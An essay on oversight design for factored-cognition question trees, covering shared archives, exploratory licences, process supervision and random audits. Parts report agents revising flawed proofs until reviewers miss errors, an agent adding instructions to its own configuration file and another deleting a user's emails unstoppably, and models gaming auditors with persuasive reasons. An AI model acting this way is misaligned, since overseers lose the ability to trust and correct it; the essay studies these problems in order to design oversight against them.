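A licence lets a worker ask why the city keeps repairing the same street, but in a strict question tree only that worker gets the answer. The worker who needs it may be in another branch and may not have started yet.

### One find in two trees

Suppose the worker estimating interest rates spends ten licensed minutes on the repaired street. In a strict tree, this happens next:

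1. Another worker reads the repair records and replies, "The ground under the street is sinking."
2. The interest worker can't use this. She reports an interest rate of 4%, and her workspace closes.
3. The worker above her uses the 4% to estimate financing costs.
4. An hour later, a worker in the construction branch estimates the cost of a tunnel under the same street. Nobody has told her about the ground, so she assumes it is firm.

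The fact could still reach the tunnel worker by the ordinary route, up one branch and down the other. The interest worker would have to include it in her reply, and the financing worker in hers. The total cost worker would then have to include it in her question about construction, and the construction worker in her question about the tunnel. If each of the four has an even chance of passing it on, it arrives one time in 16. It can't arrive at all if the question about the tunnel was sent before the fact reached the construction worker.

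Now suppose the tree has an archive. The worker who explains the repairs also files her answer there, with the street name, the date and a pointer to the repair records. Before estimating anything, the tunnel worker searches the archive for the streets on her route. She finds the entry and raises her estimate, and the four people in between don't have to do anything.

This works only if she thinks to search by the street's name and understands what sinking ground does to a tunnel. A search for "tunnel costs" would miss the entry because its writer had never heard of the tunnel. Entries should therefore record the places, objects and quantities a find is about, because its use is not yet known. Helping later workers recognize useful finds is worth some effort, because a tree that misses nine finds in ten may do slightly worse than one that never explores.

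### The colleague who has left the meeting

One critic of factored cognition argues that human understanding depends on this kind of recognition. On this view, a mind consists of many small routines that stay inactive until the right cue appears. For example, a programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because seeing a file path reminds her of an exception.

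The critic compares this to a team meeting. Someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea she tried last week without success, then speaks up. In factored cognition, she would present her report and leave before the colleague made the suggestion. The critic doubts that people can figure out very much under that restriction, but is only cautiously pessimistic about the whole approach.

An archive partly solves this problem by keeping reports after the workers who wrote them have gone. But the person in the meeting knew much more than she had put in any report, and the suggestion reminded her which part of that knowledge mattered.

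A designer could let later workers question earlier ones, much as they could in a meeting. In one version of Ought's system, a worker can attach a pointer to her whole current workspace to her reply. Someone can later reopen the workspace and ask, "Did you see anything that matters for a tunnel under this street?" A human worker may have forgotten by then, but a language model can reread the whole workspace.

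Yudkowsky reports in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that Christiano once described a similar arrangement, in which people who live for a single day pass around each other's phone numbers and nobody has any idea of the global picture. Phone numbers, like pointers, help only if the tunnel worker has a reason to call someone who works on debt.

Failed attempts are easier for later workers to find than unexplained facts. If a worker tries a cheap method of tunnelling and it doesn't work, anyone who later suggests that method can look it up by name. The critic's example is a failed attempt. The sinking street is harder to find because a later worker's question may contain no word that leads to it.

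### The dispute over links between branches

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Vaniver and Christiano disagreed about whether a tree needs direct links between its branches. Vaniver gave the example of a program that searches through possible moves in a game. Separate workers can examine unrelated moves and report upwards, but Vaniver thought the tree needed a direct link between branches if studying one move taught a worker something about another.

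Vaniver also worried about how much each worker would need to know. In the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, a single table contains everything a worker needs to take the next step, so workers can easily take turns. For creative problems in science and engineering, he expected workers would also need to know where others had looked and what they had concluded. He imagined a scientist who spends a week learning all this and then vanishes, leaving a successor to spend a week doing the same.

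Some arithmetic supports him. If a tree has 781 workspaces and each leaves 100 words, reading everything takes about five hours at 250 words a minute. A worker with 15 minutes would spend all of it reading 37 entries. But the finding about the sinking street fits in one sentence, so the volume of information matters less there than knowing whom to tell.

Christiano replied that the tree needs links between branches only if it has to be fast. Otherwise, a worker can have the other branch rerun as part of her own. The tunnel worker would ask someone to redo the work on the city's debts and look out for anything that affects tunnels. If two branches need to inform each other repeatedly, workers can replace the exchange with a longer series of reruns.

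The time needed for reruns grows quickly. Suppose a tree has ten branches, each needing 100 minutes for its own work and the results of all earlier branches. If those results are stored, the ten branches take 1,000 minutes plus some reading time. If they have to be rerun, the second branch takes 200 minutes because it repeats the first. The third takes 400 because it repeats both, including the second's rerun of the first. The time doubles with each branch, so all ten take 102,300 minutes, or 71 days. Reruns also don't help the tunnel worker choose which branch to consult, and a faithful rerun of the original question would only return 4% again.

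Christiano again proposed distillation to deal with the repeated work. A trained model supplies most of the answers, so the reruns that the method calls for in theory don't slow the training. Vaniver had mentioned AlphaGo, a program that plays Go with the help of a network trained between games. He said every short-lived worker could carry such a network, but a program that improved its intuition while considering moves would need the sideways link. Christiano considered the network a product of distillation, not part of the tree.

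The distilled model is trained on finished work, so today's tunnel worker can't use it to find out what someone discovered an hour ago. After training on many cities, it might learn that repeated repairs often indicate unstable ground, which would be a useful hint. It is less likely to retain a fact about one street from one example, and if it did, an overseer couldn't trace the fact to the worker who found it.

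### Who notices that an old result fits

A designer can choose among several ways of carrying a result to a later question:

| Mechanism | Who notices the match | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing answers to the same question | Software that compares questions | The later worker asks something different |
| Pointers | The worker who receives the pointer | It never reaches her, or she doesn't open it |
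| Searchable archive | The worker with the new question | She doesn't search, or searches for the wrong words |
| Matching workers | Someone who compares new questions with old finds | They overlook a connection or suggest too many |
| Distillation | The trained model, without explanation | It learns too late and loses single facts |

Ought proposed reusing people's earlier actions as a first step towards automation. Before showing a workspace to a person, the software checks whether anyone has already handled an identical one and, if so, repeats that person's action. This saves a lot of work on routine tasks. A more ambitious version would predict what a person would do in a similar workspace, and leave the work to people when its prediction was uncertain. Ought wanted very few mistaken matches because one wrong action can set off a series of others. If 2% of reused answers are wrong, a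 tree that reuses 50 of them has a 64% chance of including at least one error.

Kang and Li measured the benefit of reuse. Their system stores subquestions with their answers. Each subquestion names everything it refers to, so a question about where the Sazerac Company has its headquarters means the same thing whichever of the company's whiskeys prompted it. The system first searches for a stored subquestion with the same wording. If there is none, a small model judges whether any of the most similar ones has the same meaning. The system reuses an answer only if the model is at least 80% sure, because a wrongly reused answer carries an error into another question.

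Over 1,000 root questions, the system answered 23.1% of subquestions from the store and made 12.9% fewer calls to the main language model. Calls fell by a smaller percentage because the model still had to write every subquestion. Accuracy was 64.2% with reuse and 62.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reuse saved work without measurably reducing accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped the system find answers it would otherwise have missed. It wouldn't help the tunnel worker either, because she never asks why the city keeps repairing the street.

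A searchable archive can bring together different questions, but searching it well is difficult. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVOLVEMEM* that search settings chosen for a small store become less suitable as it grows. They also point out that different questions need different kinds of search. An exact keyword may be best for looking up a simple fact, while a question that combines several facts should be split up first. In their system, EvolveMem, a language model reads a log of wrong answers and adjusts the settings. The system undoes changes that make the results clearly worse.

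On a benchmark about long conversations, seven rounds of adjustment raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, from 30.5% to 54.3%. Some adjustments changed how the model wrote its answers, so better searching may not explain the whole gain. The method also needs practice questions with known answers. A designer could write some about ordinary facts in the archive, but nobody has a list of the right uses for exploratory results.

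An archive of exploratory results shouldn't penalise entries for being old or unused, as EvolveMem does. The system gradually lowers a memory's importance with age, down to a minimum, and raises its ranking when new questions mention the same people or places. This is sensible for a personal assistant, but in such an archive, a fact about the street that nobody had needed for 500 minutes would rank below popular entries when the tunnel worker finally searched for it.

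Matching workers come closest to the colleague in the meeting. Whenever a new question opens, a matching worker compares it with the stored finds and asks whether any of them might help. She has both the question and the finds in front of her, so she only has to see the connection. The worker who made the find didn't have to foresee its use, and the tunnel worker doesn't have to think of searching.

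Suppose a tree has 60 ordinary workspaces and ten exploratory finds, which makes 600 pairs of a question and a find. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need 100 minutes to check them all, which is as long as the ten exploratory questions took. A model could do it much faster. If one pair is useful, and the matcher has an 80% chance of spotting it but also flags 2% of the rest, the workers will get about 12 useless suggestions. Dismissing each takes perhaps a minute, which is worth it for a good chance of catching the useful one.

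A matcher can be far more lenient than Kang and Li's software, because a worker can reject a suggestion, whereas their software uses a stored answer in place of new work. Comparing finds one at a time misses facts that are useful only together, like the heights of the train floors and the platforms. Comparing pairs could catch these, but ten finds make 45 pairs, and a person would need seven and a half hours to compare them all with the 60 questions. These figures are assumptions, since no known experiment has tried matching workers in a question tree.

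### What research agents keep

Some AI research systems already keep a shared record that includes their failures. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to work with mathematicians. A coordinating agent divides a project into workstreams, and within each one, other agents search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs. All the agents write to one file system, so one workstream can use a program from another. The agents also exchange messages freely, unlike Ought's workers.

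The system permanently keeps the work from failed workstreams. In a sample project, a search program is too slow and a reviewing agent repeatedly rejects it. The coordinating agent reads the failure record and asks the mathematician for a better way to narrow the search. Finished reports must explain how the agents reached the result and note in the margin where claims came from.

The best example of a useful failure comes from the mathematician Marc Lackenby. He asked the system whether every finite group can be described by a list of relations such that removing any one of them would make the group infinite, which was an open problem in group theory. One workstream tried to prove this and another to disprove it. The system first returned a proof that a reviewing agent had found to be flawed. Lackenby read it anyway, noticed a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised he knew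 how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof.

The workstream that led to that proof began by looking for descriptions without the desired property, and found two. These didn't settle the problem, because a group can have many descriptions. While reviewing the workstream's report, an agent saw a way to prove the opposite of what the workstream had been looking for, and the workstream changed direction. If the system had shown Lackenby only arguments that passed review, he would have missed the one that led to the answer.

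This is good evidence for keeping failed attempts, but it is a single case. Lackenby is an expert, and he was reading an attempt at a problem he had posed himself. The agents had both the flawed proof and the reviewer's criticism and still hadn't repaired it. Recognising that a street repair matters for a tunnel requires connecting two different questions, which this case didn't test.

In another case, a person passed an exploratory result from one system to another. Gergely Bérczi had used AlphaEvolve, a program that evolves algorithms, on conjectures about the coefficients in certain expansions. It failed on the harder cases, but its output suggested a useful formula, which he included in the background he gave the AI co-mathematician. The system produced proofs of two conjectures. People were still checking the proofs in detail when Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper. Bérczi also discovered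 a key insight through a margin note. Nobody tested whether the system would have found the proofs without his background notes.

The benchmark results don't isolate the value of memory either. The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, while the underlying model alone scored 19%. But the full system also had reviewers, literature search and parallel workstreams, and no limit on how much text it could generate. Measuring what the record of failures contributes would require running the system with and without it on the same budget.

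Records of failure can also discourage people from trying again. Kang and Li's system records unanswered subquestions and shows them to the model so that it doesn't repeat them. That is reasonable when a search has found nothing. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned promising ideas after tests that were too small, and an archive of such failures could lead workers on every branch to abandon those ideas too. An entry about a failure should therefore include what the worker tried and how much effort she made. Later workers are probably more likely to try again if they read "tested on three examples in ten minutes" than if they read "doesn't work".

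### The price of a shared memory

In a strict tree, an overseer can judge a step by reading one workspace and the answers it received. An archive lets knowledge build up across workspaces. The overseer can observe this knowledge because workers write it down, but she has more to read. To learn why the tunnel estimate rose, she has to leave the construction branch and examine work on the city's debts. Copying every archive entry a worker opens into that worker's workspace would keep the record complete but make it longer.

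An archive also lets mistakes spread further. In a strict tree with 781 workspaces and four levels below the root, a wrong answer at the bottom can directly affect only the four workspaces above it, while in an archive it can affect every workspace that opens later. Review doesn't entirely prevent this. Zheng and colleagues found that agents who can't fix an argument occasionally revise it until the reviewing agents no longer detect the error. Later workers would then find that argument in the archive, marked as approved.

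Ought also noted that keeping messages short reduces one class of security vulnerabilities. An archive lets workers who would otherwise have no contact influence one another, for good or ill. If they can all read the leading answers, they may also converge on the same approach, as Virk and her co-authors observed among agents that shared results.

A small archive limits these drawbacks. If it contains only the ten exploratory answers, at 100 words each, an overseer can read it all in four minutes. The designer can also let exploratory workers add entries without reading any, which keeps their choice of questions independent. However, an archive of only exploratory answers omits whatever ordinary workers notice in passing, unless they apply for a licence to look into it.

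## Holding exploratory branches to account

In a strict question tree, an overseer can find out why a workspace exists by reading the question above it. If she opens an exploratory workspace, such as the one about the repeatedly repaired street, she learns only that a worker was allowed to follow their curiosity. The reason for a piece of work is only one of the things an overseer needs, so losing it reduces her control less than it might seem to.

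### What an overseer needs

Accountability for a branch has five parts, and the relevance test contributes unequally to them:

| Part | Contribution of the relevance test | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for the work | Supplies one for each subquestion, if workers write it down | Nothing |
| A legible record | Shows what the worker was looking for | A log of what she opened, tried and concluded |
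| A bounded cost | Removes some questions and everything below them | A budget that the software enforces |
| A check on what comes back | Tells the checker what the answer was for | Someone who verifies the answer |
| Someone who can stop it | Shows when a branch has served its purpose | A named person who can close the workspace |

Suppose a worker estimating tunnel costs asks how deep the bedrock is. The question is plainly relevant, but the worker who answers it may invent a depth, or spend three hours on a ten-minute job. The relevance test prevents neither, so a designer who uses it still has to provide the other four parts. Those parts stay in place if the designer waives the test for ten questions.

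Waiving the relevance test for exploratory branches makes it harder to decide how accurate an answer must be and when to stop. Someone who checks a bedrock depth for a tunnel estimate knows roughly how accurate it has to be, but nobody can say how accurate an explanation of street repairs should be when it has no use yet. An exploratory branch also has no obvious end point, so it needs a time limit.

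### One reason for many questions

A licence gives a reason for a whole class of questions. For the transit tree it might read, "Unexplained entries in the city's records sometimes reveal costs nobody has thought to ask about. Ten questions about them will take at most 100 minutes." An overseer can dispute this if she doubts that such entries reveal much, or thinks the contractors' records would be a better place to look.

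Ought found a small version of the same idea while building a research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that read papers about medical trials and reported whether each trial had used a placebo. It ranked the paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to a language model, which answered correctly for 71% of 48 test trials. All 14 errors were on trials that did use a placebo, and each time the ranking had missed the paragraph with the clearest evidence of it. The team then had the model answer the question for every paragraph and combine the answers, and accuracy rose to 98%.

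Most of those paragraphs had nothing to do with placebos. The model was asked about all of them because the evidence could be anywhere in the paper, without a separate justification for each. This is only an analogy, because the model had a specific target and a simple keyword search did almost as well, at 94%. But it shows that filtering by individual relevance can do more harm than good when checking takes little effort.

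With a class reason, the overseer can ask whether each question belonged to the class and whether the worker kept to the conditions, but no longer whether the question was worth its ten minutes. The class therefore needs boundaries that somebody can check, such as "entries in the published accounts that the worker reading them can't explain" rather than "anything interesting".

The person who signs the class reason also has to answer for the questions that fail, and most will fail even under a good licence. A class reason can explain why time was spent on the questions, but it can't show that each one was a sensible choice.

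### Judging steps instead of results

The main argument for asking for a reason at every step comes from process supervision, which means training or checking a system on the steps it takes. The alternative, outcome supervision, uses only the final result. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) compares process supervision to the way engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Launching many telescopes to see how often they succeeded was impractical.

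Ought gives two arguments for process supervision. First, for many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years, the outcome arrives too late to help. Second, a system trained on a measure of outcomes will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing the job. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* makes the related point that feedback on each step of a mathematical solution directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

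Reppert and his co-authors built a tool called ICE that stores the inputs and outputs of every step in a language model program, so that a developer can inspect the step that failed. One program, which described how well participants in a trial had followed their treatment, was right 53% of the time. In 80% of its errors, its answer was that the paper didn't mention the subject. The records showed that all 51 of those errors came from a step that had picked the wrong paragraph. Accuracy rose to 70% after changes to how the program picked and used paragraphs.

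The placebo program included a branch that identified the groups in each trial and asked whether one of them looked like a placebo group. The team had added it because they reasoned that way themselves when they read the papers. Their records showed that nearly all the improvement came from asking about every paragraph, and hardly any from this branch. Here, the records were more informative about the branch's value than the team's reason for adding it.

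However, Reppert and his co-authors always knew the correct answers, which made it easy to see which steps had gone wrong. The overseer of an exploratory branch has no correct answer to compare it with.

### Endorsing a step taken "to see what is there"

Ought describes an ideal process-based system in which every proposed action comes with reasoning for why it would be good, and another part of the system evaluates that reasoning. Read strictly, this requirement excludes questions asked only to see what is there.

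*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) argues that all information-gathering has this problem, even when it has a stated purpose. The essay examines a proposal by Holden Karnofsky in which an AI thinks in isolation and then proposes its next step. An auditor occasionally rates a proposal before anyone carries it out, and the rating trains only the thinking that led to that step. Training therefore never rewards the AI for the real-world effects of its actions, which removes one way it might learn to seek power, but the AI also learns to care only about how its next proposal looks.

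Suppose such an AI is designing a laser sensor for cars and proposes to buy a safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure. It may already know the answer and have learned that auditors like this sort of request. She can only reward requests that look as if they might resolve someone's uncertainty, which is much less useful than rewarding the ones that do. The essay bases this argument on the expectation that future AI will rely mainly on reinforcement learning, and warns that the argument may not apply to language models.

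This objection counts against the stated-route test at least as much as against a licence. Workers whose training rewards persuasive reasons will learn to write them. If questions are instead chosen at random from all those that meet a minimum standard, a persuasive reason gives no advantage, so workers have no motive to invent one.

An auditor can endorse an exploratory step without expecting it to succeed, much as a mining company approves test drilling without expecting any particular hole to strike ore. She approves the budget, the area and the rules of conduct. She can't endorse the choice of one question over another, because the workers propose questions out of curiosity and a random draw selects among them. This matters more if the workers are capable models that may have aims of their own, since a model could propose only questions that serve those aims. The draw limits the model's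 influence over which of its proposed questions gets asked.

The auditor's instructions have to match the rules that permit exploratory steps. If she rates those steps by the ordinary standard, she will give them low marks, and a model trained on her ratings will stop proposing them even though they are allowed.

### The case that control and creativity pull apart

Some researchers doubt that rules of conduct can do the job, because the freedom that makes a search creative also makes it hard to direct. One of them is Joel Lehman, whose maze experiments supply much of the case for exploring in the first place. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss open-ended search, in which a program keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. They describe three levels at which its behaviour can drift from what its designer wanted:

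- **The ideal objective** is what the designer hopes to get, including that nobody comes to harm.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the program rewards. In ordinary search these are close to a translation of the ideal objective. In open-ended search they are a guess about which conditions will produce something good.
- **The agents' own incentives** are whatever the resulting agents come to pursue.

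Evolution illustrates both gaps. It rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who can reason and who use birth control. Ecoffet and his co-authors consider that a happy result, but nobody could have predicted it from the reward. A licence has similar gaps. The designer wants a better answer about transit, the licence permits workers to explain odd entries, and a worker may want only to return something impressive.

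Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell one another. The second society seems too narrow to make much progress, while the first may publish a better way to make weapons. They offer this as a metaphor and say it is unclear how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk.

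Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn the worry into a definition. Imagine an observer who watches a system until time *t* and then stops learning. Call her state of knowledge M_t, and let L be her error in predicting a later product A. The system is novel if, for every later time *t′*, there is a still later time *t\** at which

E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t\*)]

The system will always eventually produce something harder to predict. It must also be learnable, so that an observer who had watched for longer would predict better. A safety check is therefore valid only for a limited time. An overseer can estimate the expected harm of the products she foresees and find it acceptable, but later products can still exceed her limit.

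If an overseer reads 20 exploratory answers and finds none harmful, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such answers are harmful. After 200 harmless answers, the figure falls to 1.5%. Both figures assume that future answers will resemble past ones, which an open-ended system doesn't guarantee.

Sheth and her co-authors cite two incidents with OpenClaw, a software agent, as early signs of the danger. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an earlier instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, which people noticed two weeks later. The first incident is a poor argument for relevance tests, because the agent was pursuing its assigned task and so had a reason for its actions. It lacked a limit that stayed in force when its memory filled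 up and a person who could stop it.

The general argument applies only weakly to ten exploratory questions in one tree, because the root question stays the same, the workers don't rewrite themselves, and work stops when the budget runs out. The argument is stronger if designers distil a model from trees that include exploratory answers, or carry an archive from one tree to the next, because the system then changes after the overseer has approved it. A licence should therefore expire after, say, 20 trees, and someone should look at recent branches before renewing it.

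*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful. It describes open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests that existing methods for safe exploration might help, such as penalising an agent for its side effects. The simplest equivalent in a question tree is to let exploratory workers read but not act. The worker on street repairs may open the city's records, but she needs a reason and separate permission to email the contractor or buy a survey. The drawback is that she will sometimes miss something she could have learned from one phone call.

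### Wide searches and flawed judges

Christiano has pointed out a danger in his own proposal to replace insight with search. A wide search is a powerful form of optimisation, and it may turn up a candidate that wins approval by exploiting a weakness in its evaluator. This can happen without anyone intending it, because with enough candidates, some will happen to be persuasive and wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator approves every good proposal and one in every 1,000 bad ones. If the tree tries 10,000 proposals and one is good, she will approve that one and about ten bad ones, so an approved proposal has a 9% chance of being good. If experienced workers instead draw up a list of 100 proposals with a 30% chance of including a good one, she will approve an average of 0.3 good proposals and 0.1 bad ones per list, so an approved proposal has a 75% chance of being good. The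 same evaluator can therefore be reliable enough for the short list but nearly useless for the long one. A bad proposal designed to exploit her weaknesses would have a better than one in 1,000 chance of approval.

Christiano replies that workers may be able to break down the evaluation as well. The tree that evaluates a proposal can be much larger than the search that found it, with each worker checking one small part for mistakes or manipulation. He expects these checks to require only easier searches than the original, so the argument need not be circular. He still considers it an open question whether small checks by workers with little information are secure enough.

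In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best arguments that his approach would fail. In a winning comment, eric_langlois challenged this reply with a point credited to William Saunders. Restricting what each worker sees makes each one harder to corrupt, but if a harmful input is recognisable only as a whole, no worker will see enough of it to notice. Another participant suggested keeping the search small, since people seeking an insight also consider relatively few possibilities and usually stop before they reach a dangerous one. This misses some good solutions, and a critic in the same discussion doubted that such a system could keep up with rivals that search without restraint.

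Ten exploratory questions chosen by lot are not a wide search in this sense, because nobody generates thousands of answers and keeps the ones a judge likes best. The danger returns if the designer selects answers that way, for instance by keeping only the most surprising. Suppose 2% of answers are surprising and true, 5% are wrong, and all the wrong ones look surprising. Then five of every seven answers the designer keeps are wrong. The designer should therefore choose which exploratory answers to archive by their accuracy, which a worker can check against the records, and not by how surprising they are.

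### How many branches to check

If 20 trees each run ten exploratory questions, an overseer has 200 branches to answer for. Suppose five are improper, because the worker invented a source, say, or opened files outside the permitted records. The overseer picks 20 branches at random and examines them closely. The chance that she finds at least one of the five is

1 − (180 · 179 · 178 · 177 · 176) / (200 · 199 · 198 · 197 · 196) = 0.41

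The fraction is the chance that all five improper branches are among the 180 she doesn't examine. The result depends heavily on how common improper branches are:

| Branches checked, out of 200 | Chance of finding any if 1 is improper | If 5 are improper | If 20 are improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41% | 89% |
| 50 | 25% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 90 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A random check of 20 branches will probably reveal routine abuse of the licence, but it can easily miss a few bad branches. The table's detection rates are also optimistic, because they assume that the overseer recognises every improper branch she sees. If she recognises four in five, the 41% chance of detection falls to 34%.

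Finding one bad branch also leaves the other four in the tree. To be 95% sure of catching all five, she would have to examine 198 of the 200 branches. Random audits can therefore keep workers honest, and in Karnofsky's proposal a small number of audits is enough to train a model, but they can't keep a particular false answer out of the tree.

Holding exploratory branches to account requires somebody to check every answer that comes back, which is practical if each check is brief. Comparing a short answer with the source it cites might take two minutes, or 400 minutes for all 200 answers, while examining 90 branches closely at ten minutes each would take 900. The brief checks take 20 minutes per tree, a fifth of a 100-minute exploratory reserve, and the designer should count them as part of the time spent exploring.

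Checking an answer before filing it in the archive is safer than waiting until a later worker wants to use it, because an entry can influence people who only read it. Waiting could save time, though. Even with checks before filing, someone may still have to correct entries later. If each check has a 20% chance of missing a bad answer, the chance of catching all of five bad answers is only 33%.

Checking answers doesn't reveal wasted time. A worker who reads the newspaper for ten minutes and then reports "nothing found" is lying, but the lie does no direct harm to the tree. Random audits suit this problem better, because one idle branch hardly matters and audits quickly expose a worker who is habitually idle. Software can do part of both the checking and the auditing by flagging any branch that ran over time or opened a forbidden file.

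### When to score exploratory workers

Managers who want people to try new things also have to decide when to judge their performance. Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso studied this question in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. They started with advice from a supposed previous manager whose strategy made a reasonable profit. A different location allowed a better strategy, but finding it meant experimenting, usually at a loss.

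One group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from all 20 rounds, and the third received half the profits from the last ten rounds only. By the final round, about 80% of the third group had settled on the best location, compared with about 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group that shared profits from every round. The threat of dismissal for poor early results discouraged exploration, and a promised payment on dismissal partly restored it.

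The fixed wage didn't penalize failure either, but it did worse than the delayed reward, so the experiment supports combining tolerance of early failure with a reward for eventual success. For a question tree, this suggests not scoring an exploratory answer on its usefulness when it arrives, since most answers look useless then, and not penalizing the worker when an overseer stops a branch.

An important difference is that a lemonade seller who loses money in round three is still there in round 15 to profit from what she learned, whereas a worker in a tree leaves after 15 minutes. The designer could reward the worker later if someone uses her answer, but luck would outweigh any difference in skill. Distinguishing a worker who finds stepping stones 2% of the time from one who finds them 4% of the time would take about 1,100 questions from each, by the formula for comparing two success rates.

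Late rewards also conflict with process supervision. If a worker is rewarded whenever someone uses her answer, she has an incentive to make it look useful, and the designer has brought back the outcome measure that Ought wanted to avoid. It seems better to judge conduct and results separately. An auditor can score each worker's conduct immediately by checking whether she stayed within the licence, opened the sources she cites and reported them accurately. The designer can pool later results from many trees to decide whether to renew the licence and how many minutes to give it. Since those results don't affect the individual worker's score, she gains nothing by exaggerating.

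### A licence record and its abuses

Each exploratory question should leave a record that someone can read in a minute. For the street repairs it might look like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Licence | Unexplained entries in the city's records; expires after tree 20 |
| Reason for the class | Such entries sometimes reveal costs nobody has asked about |
| Signed by | The worker at the root and the overseer |
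| Question | Why does the city keep repairing this street? |
| Proposed by | The worker estimating interest rates |
| How chosen | By lot, from 23 questions that met the minimum standard |
| Permitted actions | Reading public records; no messages, purchases or changes to files |
| Minutes allowed and used | 10 and 8 |
| Sources opened | Three repair reports, with pointers |
| Answer | All three reports blame sinking ground |
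| Checked by | A second worker, against the reports |
| Who can stop it | The overseer; she did not |
| Later use | Estimate for the tunnel under the street |

The last entry will stay empty for most questions. The software should create the record before the work begins. Otherwise, a worker who wastes ten minutes on something else can call it exploration afterwards.

The most obvious abuse is to label idle work exploratory, and the list of sources is a partial defence against it. A worker who opened nothing should have to explain why, but an auditor can't use the list to distinguish a worker who opened three reports without reading them from one who read them and found nothing useful. Workers may also count ordinary work against the exploratory reserve. An auditor can catch this by applying the stated-route test in reverse: if the worker could easily have written down a use for the answer,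 the question didn't need an exploratory licence.

People can also exploit the rules. A worker can submit 20 versions of her favourite question to improve her chances in the draw, or get round the ten-minute limit by splitting a long investigation into several short ones. Limits on proposals per worker and questions per topic deal with both. A worker who wants to see the city's payroll files may describe her interest as exploratory, so the rules on permitted actions have to apply whatever the label. The people who sign licences can abuse them by defining a class so broadly that it covers everything, or by renewing a licence every 20 trees without reading any of the branches.

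A worker can also follow every rule and still defeat the purpose by asking only safe questions. "How many lampposts does the city own?" is easy to check and can be answered in ten minutes, so it would earn full marks for conduct. An auditor who looked at that branch alone would find nothing wrong, and the designer might need the results of a hundred trees to notice that the licence was producing only safe questions.
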